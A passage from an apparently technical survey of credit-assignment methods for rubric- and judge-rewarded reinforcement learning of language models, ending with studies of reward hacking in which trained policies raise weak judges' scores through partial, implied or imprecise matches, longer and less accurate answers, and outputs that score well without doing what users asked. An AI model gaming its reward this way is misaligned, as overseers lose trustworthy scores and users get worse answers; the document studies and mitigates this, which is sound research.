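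*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, assigns credit more cautiously. It matches each criterion to a sentence in the response and applies that criterion's advantage to every token up to the end of the sentence, or to the whole response if it finds no match. Later text can't have caused the matched sentence, so excluding it removes noise without removing deserved credit, as long as nothing in that text, such as a correction, affects the verdict.

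A trainer can also score steps without a judge. *PAMT* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains translation models that reason in steps before translating. A frozen copy of the policy measures how likely the reference translation is after each step. If $\phi_k$ is the log-probability of the reference after $k$ steps, the reward for step $k$ is $\phi_k - \phi_{k-1}$. Suppose the log-probability is −40 at the start and then −34, −37 and −30 after three steps. The step rewards are +6, −3 and +7, which add up to the total improvement of 10. This takes one scoring pass per step but no extra generation.

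PAMT spreads each step's reward evenly over its tokens and credits each token with all the rewards from that point on. The first token of the second step therefore gets −3 + 7 = +4 from the step rewards, so a mistake that the model later repairs can still earn credit. The last token of the first step gets only a small share of the +6, even if that word made the step useful. Placing the whole +6 on the last token would avoid this, since every token in the step would then get full credit for it. The method also needs a reference answer, so it suits translation better than open-ended advice, where a good step may lead to an answer quite unlike the reference.

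### Sampling new endings

The most direct way to find out what a step contributed is to finish the response several times from just before it and from just after it. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, uses such continuations in place of a value model. With $K$ continuations from each point, the estimates are

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K} R^{(m)}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{step}} = \hat V_{\text{after}} - \hat V_{\text{before}}$$

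where $R^{(m)}$ is the reward of continuation $m$. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed before the step and 6 of 8 after it, the step has an advantage of +0.375.

Eight continuations are too few to detect small effects, as Teng and colleagues found with early tokens. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, measuring the change with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 800 continuations from the start of the step and another 800 from its end.

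A judge adds even more computation. Eight responses of ten steps each have 72 intermediate points. Eight continuations from each point make 576, which is as much text as 288 full responses. If the judge scores ten criteria in separate calls, the group needs 5,760 more calls on top of the usual 80.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) found that a small number of branches can be worth the extra compute. Its method samples four alternative branches from each run of a software-writing agent and uses the difference in test results to assign credit. Every method tested had 48 hours of H100 GPU time per training run. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, agents trained with this method solved 36.2%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO. A control that used the branches only to replace a run with a better one reached 34.4%, so most of the gain seems to come from assigning credit rather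 than from finding better solutions. The results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.8 points.

Software tests give nearly exact rewards, but a judge's scores contain errors. Subtracting one branch's score from another's combines the errors in both. If those errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.10, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14.

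*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) challenges VinePPO's assumption that feeding a partial text back into the model restores the exact state in which it wrote the next token. In practice the probabilities differ slightly, because rounding depends on how the hardware groups its calculations. VinePPO samples only a few continuations per point, so sampling noise is probably a much bigger problem for it. The rounding differences matter more for methods that try to measure the effect of a single token.

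### Replaying a response with and without its rubric

*CoRT*, published in July 2026, starts from rubric rewards and needs no new responses. The policy writes a group of responses to a prompt that includes the criteria, and GRPO computes their advantages as usual. The policy then scores each finished response again, token by token, with the criteria removed from the prompt. The contrast for a token is

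$$\delta_{i,t} = \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, \text{criteria}, y_{i,<t}) - \log \pi(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

Suppose one criterion asks the response to end with a question. The policy might give the final question mark a probability of 0.9 with the criteria and 0.1 without them, a contrast of 2.2. A technical term in the middle might have a probability of 0.6 either way, a contrast of zero. CoRT treats the contrast as a sign of how much the token depends on the rubric. It converts the contrasts into bounded weights, normalises them within the response, and multiplies the advantage by each token's weight. If the question mark had a weight of 2 and the technical term 0.9, an advantage of +0.5 would become +1.0 for the question mark and +0.45 for the term.

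CoRT adds one scoring pass per response, which is much faster than generating the response because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. It needs no further judge calls and no separate marking model. Across several instruction-tuned models and instruction-following benchmarks, with both coarser and finer rewards, it improved on matched uniform-credit GRPO in the vast majority of comparisons, by an average of 4.4 points. It was also competitive with methods that train a model to locate the relevant tokens.

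The gain nearly disappeared when Zhu and colleagues tested CoRT on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the medical and scientific prompts from Gunjal and colleagues, with eight responses per prompt and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The table shows scores on three of the seven benchmarks and the average across all seven, graded first by the training judge and then by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Method | HealthBench | MedQA | GPQA Diamond | Average | Average, second judge |
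|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.9 | 72.0 | 49.7 | 55.3 | 56.4 |
| Uniform credit | 47.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| CoRT | 48.0 | 75.9 | 47.7 | 60.7 | 61.2 |
| CoCA | 54.3 | 77.6 | 54.4 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

CoRT scored 0.4 points above uniform credit with the first judge and 0.2 points below it with the second. The tasks may explain much of the difference from the original result. Instructions about format or wording often concern a few identifiable tokens, while a medical criterion such as "explains why the dose is safe" may depend on several sentences. The prompts in these runs also omitted the rubric, whereas CoRT was designed for prompts that state the criteria.

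*Using Experience Twice* (2026) uses a similar contrast to train agents over several turns, but adds it to the advantage instead of turning it into a weight. A token's credit can then have the opposite sign to the response's score, which CoRT's positive weights don't allow.

### Dividing the advantage by criterion first

CoCA, which did best in the table, splits the advantage among the criteria before it divides any credit among the tokens. Since the reward is a weighted sum of verdicts, so is the advantage (without division by the standard deviation). The contribution of criterion $k$ to response $i$ is

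$$A_{ik} = \frac{w_k\,(s_{ik} - \mu_k)}{\sum_{l:\,w_l>0} w_l}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the group's average score on the criterion. In the original four-response example, A is accurate but incomplete. Its contributions are +0.375 for accuracy and −0.25 for completeness, which add up to +0.125. B, which is complete but inaccurate, has −0.125 and +0.25, and the same total.

To find the relevant tokens, CoCA adds one criterion at a time to the prompt and measures how much the policy's probabilities for the next token change. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. If $d_{ik,t}$ is the divergence at token $t$, the token-level advantage is

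$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_k A_{ik}\,\omega_{ik,t}, \qquad \omega_{ik,t} = T_i\,\frac{e^{\beta d_{ik,t}}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta d_{ik,u}}}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens and $\beta$ controls how strongly the credit is concentrated. If a sentence in A has a weight of 3 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness, its advantage is $3 \times 0.375 - 0.5 \times 0.25 = +1.0$. A sentence with the opposite weights gets −0.56. Training can therefore encourage one part of a response and discourage another, and it can learn from a silent group in which different responses met different criteria.

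To save computation, CoCA does this only for the two criteria with the largest contributions and leaves the others uniform. This takes at most two extra scoring passes per response. Using all the criteria would have added only 0.5 points in medicine and 0.3 in science.

The gain over uniform credit was 4.2 points with the training judge and 3.4 with the second judge. It also appeared on MedQA and GPQA Diamond, which have known answers. The average gain was 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B but only 1.3 for Olmo3-7B. In medicine, the model trained with CoCA met 46.3% of the criteria that the original model had failed, compared with 36.7% for the model trained with uniform credit. It also failed fewer of the criteria that the original model had met.

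Zhu and colleagues also compared training time. On the same eight GPUs, CoCA scored 55.6% on the medical validation questions after about 39 hours, while uniform credit scored 47.8% after about 37 hours, so the extra passes can't account for the gain. The choice of $\beta$ might account for a little of it, because the main comparison used the values that gave the best average scores in each field, 5 in medicine and 3 in science. Repeated training runs would show how much of the gain is due to chance.

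The measure seems to find relevant text. For 1,000 pairs of a criterion and a response, GPT-6 Astra marked the words that addressed the criterion, and Zhu and colleagues checked a fifth of the pairs by hand. The divergence was higher on the marked words in 98.8% of pairs, though it was at least twice as high in only 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones.

Replacing the divergence with the change in the log-probability of the token actually written, a quantity close to CoRT's contrast, lowered the average from 64.5% to 54.2%, probably because of how the signed change treats failures. If a response states an unsafe dose, showing the policy a criterion about safe doses makes that statement less likely. A weight that rises with the signed change is then smallest on the words that should be penalised. The divergence is high wherever the criterion changes what the policy would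 write, in either direction, and may be high where a missing warning should have come. It also depends only on the text before the token, so apart from the normalisation, it doesn't favour one word over another at the same position. CoRT did much better than this variant, perhaps because it bounds its weights.

Randomly shuffling CoCA's weights within each response gave 53.1%, below even the untrained model. Shuffled weights average 1 at every position, so they don't change the average update and mainly add noise. That noise can be large, since with $\beta = 5$ one token's weight can be up to 32 times another's. The 11.4-point gap between CoCA and the shuffled version includes the effect of this noise, so it doesn't prove that the original weights were accurate. The comparison with uniform credit is a better measure of what CoCA adds. Li, Kang and colleagues' random weights, which ranged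 from 0 to 1, lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

Wrong verdicts from the judge are a greater risk for CoCA than for uniform credit. Uniform credit sums the criteria, which dilutes one wrong verdict among several correct ones. CoCA concentrates the error on the sentences that concern that criterion, where it may outweigh everything else.

### What a change in likelihood measures

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* questions whether tokens that react to extra information deserve more credit. It had the policy rescore 400 solutions to maths problems under two opposite prompts. One said the answer was correct and lavishly praised the solution, and the other said the answer was wrong and condemned the solution. If changes in a token's likelihood reflected correctness, the two prompts should shift it in opposite directions. Among tokens whose likelihood changed clearly under both prompts,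 91% to 96% shifted in the same direction.

The largest changes were on words such as "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and operators hardly moved. The paper's method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), therefore gives sensitive tokens *less* credit. A token's sensitivity $s$ is the larger of its two changes in log-probability, ignoring the sign. Its weight is 1 if $s$ is below 0.05, and otherwise

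$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\right)$$

before dividing by the average weight in the response. A token with a sensitivity of 0.15 has a weight of 0.87, and no weight falls below 0.8. The added computation is two scoring passes per response.

CSCR averaged 53.7% over five sets of competition problems with Qwen3-1.7B, against 49.0% for GRPO, and 73.3% with Qwen3-4B, against 71.2%. These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. At most 18% of the tokens lost any credit, none lost more than a fifth of it, and the others gained less than 4%. Increasing the weight of the same sensitive tokens by up to 20% instead also improved on GRPO. Since opposite changes both helped, the benefit can't come entirely from giving credit to the right tokens. The policy trained with CSCR also wrote longer solutions, up to about 11,500 tokens compared with under 10,000, so the same number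 of updates took more computation.

The evidence against using the *direction* of a change is stronger. In one experiment, the sign of a token's credit depended on whether its likelihood rose or fell when the policy was given the correct answer. This reversed the sign for only 1.5% to 5% of tokens, but training collapsed within about 30 updates.

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with rubrics. They trained the policy without the rubric to match the probabilities it gives with the rubric, and its average score fell from 55.3% to 50.4%. They use a small example to show how imitating a better policy can lower the reward. Three possible tokens have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50% without the rubric, and 30%, 5% and 65% with it. Adding the rubric raises the average reward from 0.275 to 0.325. But a small step towards the second set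 of probabilities lowers the average reward. The best token starts out too rare to gain much at first, so most of the probability that the middle token loses goes to the worst one.

CSCR and CoCA treat sensitive tokens in opposite ways, but they measure sensitivity to different things. General praise or blame mostly affects the tone of a solution, while a single criterion affects the passages that address it. The tasks differ too. Connecting words matter much less than numbers in a calculation. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) measured importance by shifts in the policy's own probabilities on GSM8K and likewise ended up favouring calculations over connecting text. It improved on uniform credit with three models, and inverting its weights hurt performance. In advice that a judge grades, however, a "but" that introduces a warning may matter a great deal.

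### Using the reward model's gradients

If the scorer is a reward model that the trainer can run locally, its internal calculations can show which words it responded to. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, call their method DATC. A reward model turns each token into a list of numbers before reading it. The gradient of the score with respect to these numbers gives a rough estimate of how the score would change if another token stood in that place. Let $C_t(b)$ be the estimated score with token $b$ at position $t$, minus the average over the policy's possible choices there. The credit for the token $y_t$ that the policy chose is

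$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[p_t(y_t)\,C_t(y_t) - \sum_b p_t(b)^2\,C_t(b)\right]$$

where $p_t(b)$ is the policy's probability for token $b$. If the policy was evenly split between two words, one estimated at +1 and the other at −1, and $\sigma$ is 1, then choosing the better word has a credit of +0.5 and choosing the worse one has −0.5.

DATC turns the credits into weights that also depend on the response's advantage $\hat A$:

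$$\hat A_t = \hat A \cdot T\,\frac{e^{\hat A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\hat A d_u/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls the spread. Take a response of three tokens with credits of +0.5, 0 and −0.5, and $\tau = 1$. If its advantage is +1, the tokens get +1.52, +0.92 and +0.56. If it is −1, they get −0.56, −0.92 and −1.52. Training still discourages the good word in a bad response, but less than the others.

When the exponents are small, the formula is approximately

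$$\hat A_t \approx \hat A + \frac{\hat A^2}{\tau}\,(d_t - \bar d)$$

where $\bar d$ is the average credit in the response. The second term has the same sign whether the response was good or bad. DATC is therefore roughly GRPO plus a direct push towards words that the reward model's gradient favours. This adds real information, but it also ties the policy more closely to the reward model's preferences.

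The four settings used two model families, each starting from either a lightly fine-tuned base model or the official instruction-tuned version. The table shows the training reward on held-out prompts and the win rates on two benchmarks of general requests. The DATC figures are averages over three runs.

| Policy | Reward, GRPO | Reward, DATC | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
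|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 10.9 | 13.4 | 37.4% | 49.6% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 13.8 | 14.4 | 72.8% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 4.6 | 11.8 | 9.7% | 12.6% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 24.7 | 21.6% | 27.1% | 8.4% | 9.4% |

DATC was ahead in every case, but by very different amounts. The 12-point gain for the Qwen base model is the largest in any of these comparisons. For the instruction-tuned Qwen model, the gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points are smaller than the standard deviation between DATC's own runs. With the Llama base model, the reward more than doubled while the win rates rose by only 2 to 3 points, which is consistent with DATC following the reward model more closely. DATC increased GPU time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

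Removing the direction from the credit and keeping only its size reduced the Qwen base model's AlpacaEval win rate to 1.5%, below the 7.0% it had before reinforcement learning. The approximation suggests this happened because the second term made unlikely tokens more common in good and bad responses alike. Without its direction, the credit is never negative, and it tends to be larger for tokens with low probability under the policy. Shuffling the full method's weights did less harm, giving a win rate of 32.6%, somewhat below GRPO's 37.4%.

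DATC needs a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy and gives access to its gradients, which rules out a judge available only through a paid service. A judge with open weights might work if the reward were its expected rating. Testing this would be useful because all four settings used reward models trained on preferences and none used a rubric.

### Using the policy's own uncertainty

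A token can matter only if the policy could have chosen something else. This is the reason for weighting tokens by entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_b p_t(b)\log p_t(b)$$

GTPO, which Hu and colleagues cite, uses entropy to shape token rewards. In the simplest form of this weighting, a token's weight is its entropy divided by the response's average. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.69, and a choice with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06, so the first would count about 12 times as much as the second. The added computation is negligible because the policy has already calculated the probabilities.

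Even without entropy weights, GRPO updates tokens the policy is unsure of much more strongly than tokens it is confident in, and the weights amplify this imbalance. Raising a token's log-probability changes the policy's output scores in proportion to 1 minus the token's probability. With the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets a push 50 times as strong as one with a probability of 0.99.

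Entropy also contains no information about the reward, so it can be high where the choice makes no difference to the judge. In experiments with CSCR, strongly increasing the credit of sensitive tokens, many of them connecting words, raised the policy's average entropy from about 0.2 to between 0.6 and 0.8 and hardly improved its accuracy. This suggests a further risk in weighting credit by entropy, but only indirectly, because sensitivity and entropy are different measures. For judge rewards, entropy is probably more useful for choosing where to sample new endings than for deciding how much credit to give each token.

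### A comparison at equal computation

For methods that only rescore existing responses, equal computation would change little, since they add less than 10% to training time in the experiments that measured it. Equal tuning matters more, because unequal weights change the size of the gradient even when they average 1, so each method needs its own learning rate. For methods that sample new endings, equal computation is decisive. The total should include every judge call, and the uniform-credit run should be free to use the same amount of computation on more prompts or larger groups.

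A fair test would train the same policy in five ways, with the same prompts, rubrics and judge: uniform credit, CoRT, CoCA, a version of *V-Rubrics* in which the judge quotes the sentence that settles each criterion, and sampled continuations. A sixth condition with shuffled CoCA weights would show how much the noise hurts performance. Each condition would need several training runs, and a reference judge would score the results. The prompts should call for answers of very different lengths. If uniform credit slows training, the other methods' lead over it should grow with answer length. An equal lead on short answers would suggest another cause, such as larger effective steps.

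To test the weights directly, the researchers would insert one false sentence into each of several hundred sound responses and measure how much of the negative credit falls on it. They would also delete a required warning from other responses to see whether any method can assign blame for an omission. Repeating the training runs with a weaker judge would show how accurate the judge needs to be. CoCA and the quoting judge rely on individual verdicts, so their lead over uniform credit should shrink fastest as those verdicts get worse.

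## Whether a higher judge score means a better response

Methods for estimating advantages and dividing credit help the policy raise the judge's scores with fewer responses, but they don't change which responses the judge scores highest. If the judge or the rubric consistently gives worse responses higher scores, a more efficient optimiser trains the policy to produce those responses sooner. On this view, systematic scoring errors limit training more than the choice of optimiser does.

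*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable training rewards, finds that rubric judges err mostly by marking criteria as met when the response has not met them. On the harder half of one set of disputed criteria, 18 judges had balanced accuracies between 56% and 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two sources of undeserved reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

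$$R_i = Q_i + B_i + \varepsilon_i$$

As before, $Q_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The new term, $B_i$, is the effect of the judge's biases. It doesn't average out, so the policy can raise its average reward by raising either $Q$ or $B$. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training in which the average of $B$ rises while the average of $Q$ stays level or falls.

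A response can get an undeserved score because the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met, or because the rubric leaves out something important. Suppose the rubric for responses A to D listed only completeness. B and C would have advantages of +1, and A and D would have −1. Training would discourage A, the only accurate response, even though all the judge's verdicts were correct.

If $R^{\text{ref}}$ is the reward that a fully reliable judge would give with the same rubric, the total error is

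$$R - Q = (R - R^{\text{ref}}) + (R^{\text{ref}} - Q)$$

The first bracket is the judge's error and the second is the rubric's error. Nobody has a fully reliable judge, so researchers estimate $R^{\text{ref}}$ with stronger models that they don't use in training.

### The same policy with a weak and a strong judge

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, examines both kinds of error. The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific prompts. The two runs in each field differed only in the training judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judge.

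Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria of 300 test prompts. $N$ is 1 for a new credit, $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit, and each is 0 otherwise. The rate is conservative because a credit counts as valid if even one panel member accepts it.

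| Measure | Medicine, weak judge | Medicine, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree with the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly credit | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that wrongly reject | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate in training | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

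The first three rows describe the judges' verdicts on the untrained policy's responses. In medicine, that policy met just under 30% of the criteria by weight, so ordinary errors would already make about a third of the weak judge's credits wrong. The rise from 39% is therefore more informative than the starting level.

The share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly can rise even if the number of mistakes doesn't. If the policy newly meets 6% of the criteria between two checkpoints and the judge wrongly credits another 4%, that share is 40%. If real progress later slows to 2% and the mistakes stay at 4%, the share rises to 67%. It also doesn't count credits that disappear between checkpoints.

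The two judges' scores over time provide firmer evidence. The weak medical judge's reward kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's reward for the same policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off and ended at 0.36. Training therefore produced real improvement before the scores diverged. Larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher panel rewards, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

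HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, gave a similar picture. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 prompts:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 300 | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the policy lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200 but remained well above its starting point. Each setting had only one training run, so the gap of nearly 4 points at the end is better supported than the small decline.

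### What the judges got wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistaken credits from the four main runs. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each mistake in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The earlier case of the patient who needs a safe dose of bicarbonate can illustrate them:

- Partial satisfaction, 36.0%: the criterion asks for a dose and the reason for it, and the judge gives credit for the dose alone.
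- Implied content, 34.6%: the response never mentions the danger of correcting the acidity too fast, but the judge infers the warning from its cautious advice.
- Imprecise matching, 29.4%: the criterion specifies 150 mEq, and the judge accepts a general discussion of bicarbonate treatment.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of mistake was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy seems to have triggered the same kinds of mistake more often rather than new ones. Because GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, the taxonomy may miss errors that the panel shares.

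In the largest subgroup, which accounts for 32.9% of the mistakes, the judge overlooks one of several parts that a criterion requires. Splitting these compound criteria would address such mistakes, but a plain sum would then reward each part on its own, which is the problem that ProRubric and GEAR address.

### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each test prompt. The policy then scores those responses with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalisation gap is

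$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If a response averages −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, it contributes −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write, unprompted, much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. It stopped closing partway through training with the weak judges but kept closing to the end with the strong ones. The training judge's own reward did not show when the gap had stopped closing.

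In the medical runs with the weak judge, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap had a modest benefit. Across the three policy sizes, this method lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward compared with the best checkpoint, while choosing by the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

The signal also depends on the rubric being right. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when the policy had the rubric, about twice what any trained checkpoint scored without it. The rubric-guided responses are therefore a good target for meeting the criteria, but they may not be good responses if the criteria are incomplete.

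### When a correct verdict rewards a worse answer

The strong medical judge made relatively few mistakes, yet the policy it trained was not clearly better. When the panel models compared responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their ratings, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
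|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of error and unwanted-content criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses also nearly tripled in length, and longer answers contained more false claims. Meeting more of the presence criteria had almost no correlation with the *proportion* of claims that were false, so the policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

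This is good evidence that the rubrics omitted something, though the size of the omission depends on how the models judged without them. Their instructions defined five qualities, including conciseness, and required them to rank a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These instructions are themselves a generic rubric, and they penalise exactly what the training rubrics left out. On HealthBench prompts, overall quality fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

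The length bias of the original GRPO objective may also have made responses longer. All the runs used the same optimiser, so comparing them can't separate this effect from the rubric's. The judge did affect length, however, as medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one.

### Experiments with known errors

In ordinary training, nobody knows the value of the bias term $B$. Wang and colleagues set it in advance by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature unrelated to the task. They trained Qwen3-4B with four such biases on each of two datasets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice.

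Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. In the other two it had not appeared by the end of training. Group comparison helps explain why the timing varies, because the bonus affects the advantages only if some responses in a group have the favoured feature and others don't. A feature that appears in one response in a thousand is present in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

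Training without the added bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, while the three hacked medical policies scored between 36.1% and 44.4%. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the unbiased run scored 33.3% and the hacked ones between 23.7% and 27.3%. Scores on the general benchmark Arena-Hard did not drop consistently, so a broad test with its own judge might not have revealed the damage.

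In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is safer if it reasons before scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some giving a score directly and others reasoning first. These smaller models then judged three policies during GRPO training.

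Training with judges that scored directly always led to reward hacking, whatever the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, performance peaked higher and declined later. Neither penalising drift from the starting policy nor giving the largest judge a rubric for each prompt prevented reward hacking, although the rubrics raised that judge's agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a 100-point scale.

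With reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose throughout training, but both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 rated bad responses highly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to score well without doing what users had asked. That policy had won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which placed it above several frontier models.

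A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how the policy trained with it would develop. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge that trained this policy scored 85.9 for agreement, lower than the largest direct judge with rubrics, yet the policies trained with these two judges developed quite differently. *Checking the Checkers* cites a similar mismatch, in which a checklist judge trained better policies than specialised reward models that beat it on a standard benchmark.

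The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Without that training stage, they too led to ordinary reward hacking. A plausible explanation is that they learned the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited the training judge also exploited the reference judge.

### Stronger judges and changing rubrics

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In the Scale AI runs, the overall ratings GPT-5.4 gave without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge therefore made the declines much smaller, even where the rubric was incomplete, but didn't eliminate them. In the best case, the trained policy still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

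*Rubric Dropout* keeps the weak judge but randomly drops about 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. The judge scores every response in a group on the same remaining criteria, so the responses remain comparable. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge for training Qwen3 models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the reference judge. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

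| Test | Criteria dropped | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | None | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | About half | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| ResearchQA | About half | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Without dropout, the reference score on HealthBench-Hard peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropout slowed the decline but hardly raised the peak. On ResearchQA, stopping the run without dropout at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5%, ten points more than dropout achieved late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful when checking for the best stopping point is impractical. With one run per condition, its small lead at the peak may be due to chance.

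The paper suggests that dropout works by adding noise to advantages that depend on a single criterion. Dividing by the group's standard deviation may also contribute. If training drops half the criteria, a group whose responses differ on only one criterion gives a full-strength update half the time and none otherwise, so its average strength is 50%. If the responses differ on many independent criteria of equal weight, some differences always remain, and the average update keeps about $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71%, of its strength. Without the division, both groups would keep 50%, so the division makes dropout give relatively more weight to groups with broad differences in quality.

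POW3R takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to criteria whose verdicts vary most within the group. It did worse, averaging 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard late in training, below the run with no dropout. The experiment didn't include normalising first, which shifts weight towards the criteria that vary least.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Dropout can't add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find gaps in rubrics before training begins, and they distinguish omitted criteria from underspecified ones. With an omitted criterion, a rubric for a question about France's capital might check only for "Paris", so an answer that places Paris in Asia would earn full marks. An underspecified criterion might require a definition without saying what it must contain, so a wrong definition could receive credit.

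The RubricArmor method looks for flawed responses that earn full marks, revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and repeats. On nine sets of paired responses, the repaired rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain came from improving the criteria rather than adding more.

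Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts and compared five scores for each. RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons, though often by a small margin. Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 42.4% with RubricArmor, 42.2% with the next-best rubrics and 40.0% before training. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 24.3%, 22.8% and 15.6%. These scores were measured after training, so they show somewhat better policies but not whether the training judge's score diverged less from true quality during training. RubricArmor also relies on a language model to judge which flaws are real, and that model's mistakes can enter the repaired rubric.

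Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric should concentrate on telling excellent responses from merely good ones. Their reasoning starts from the best possible policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

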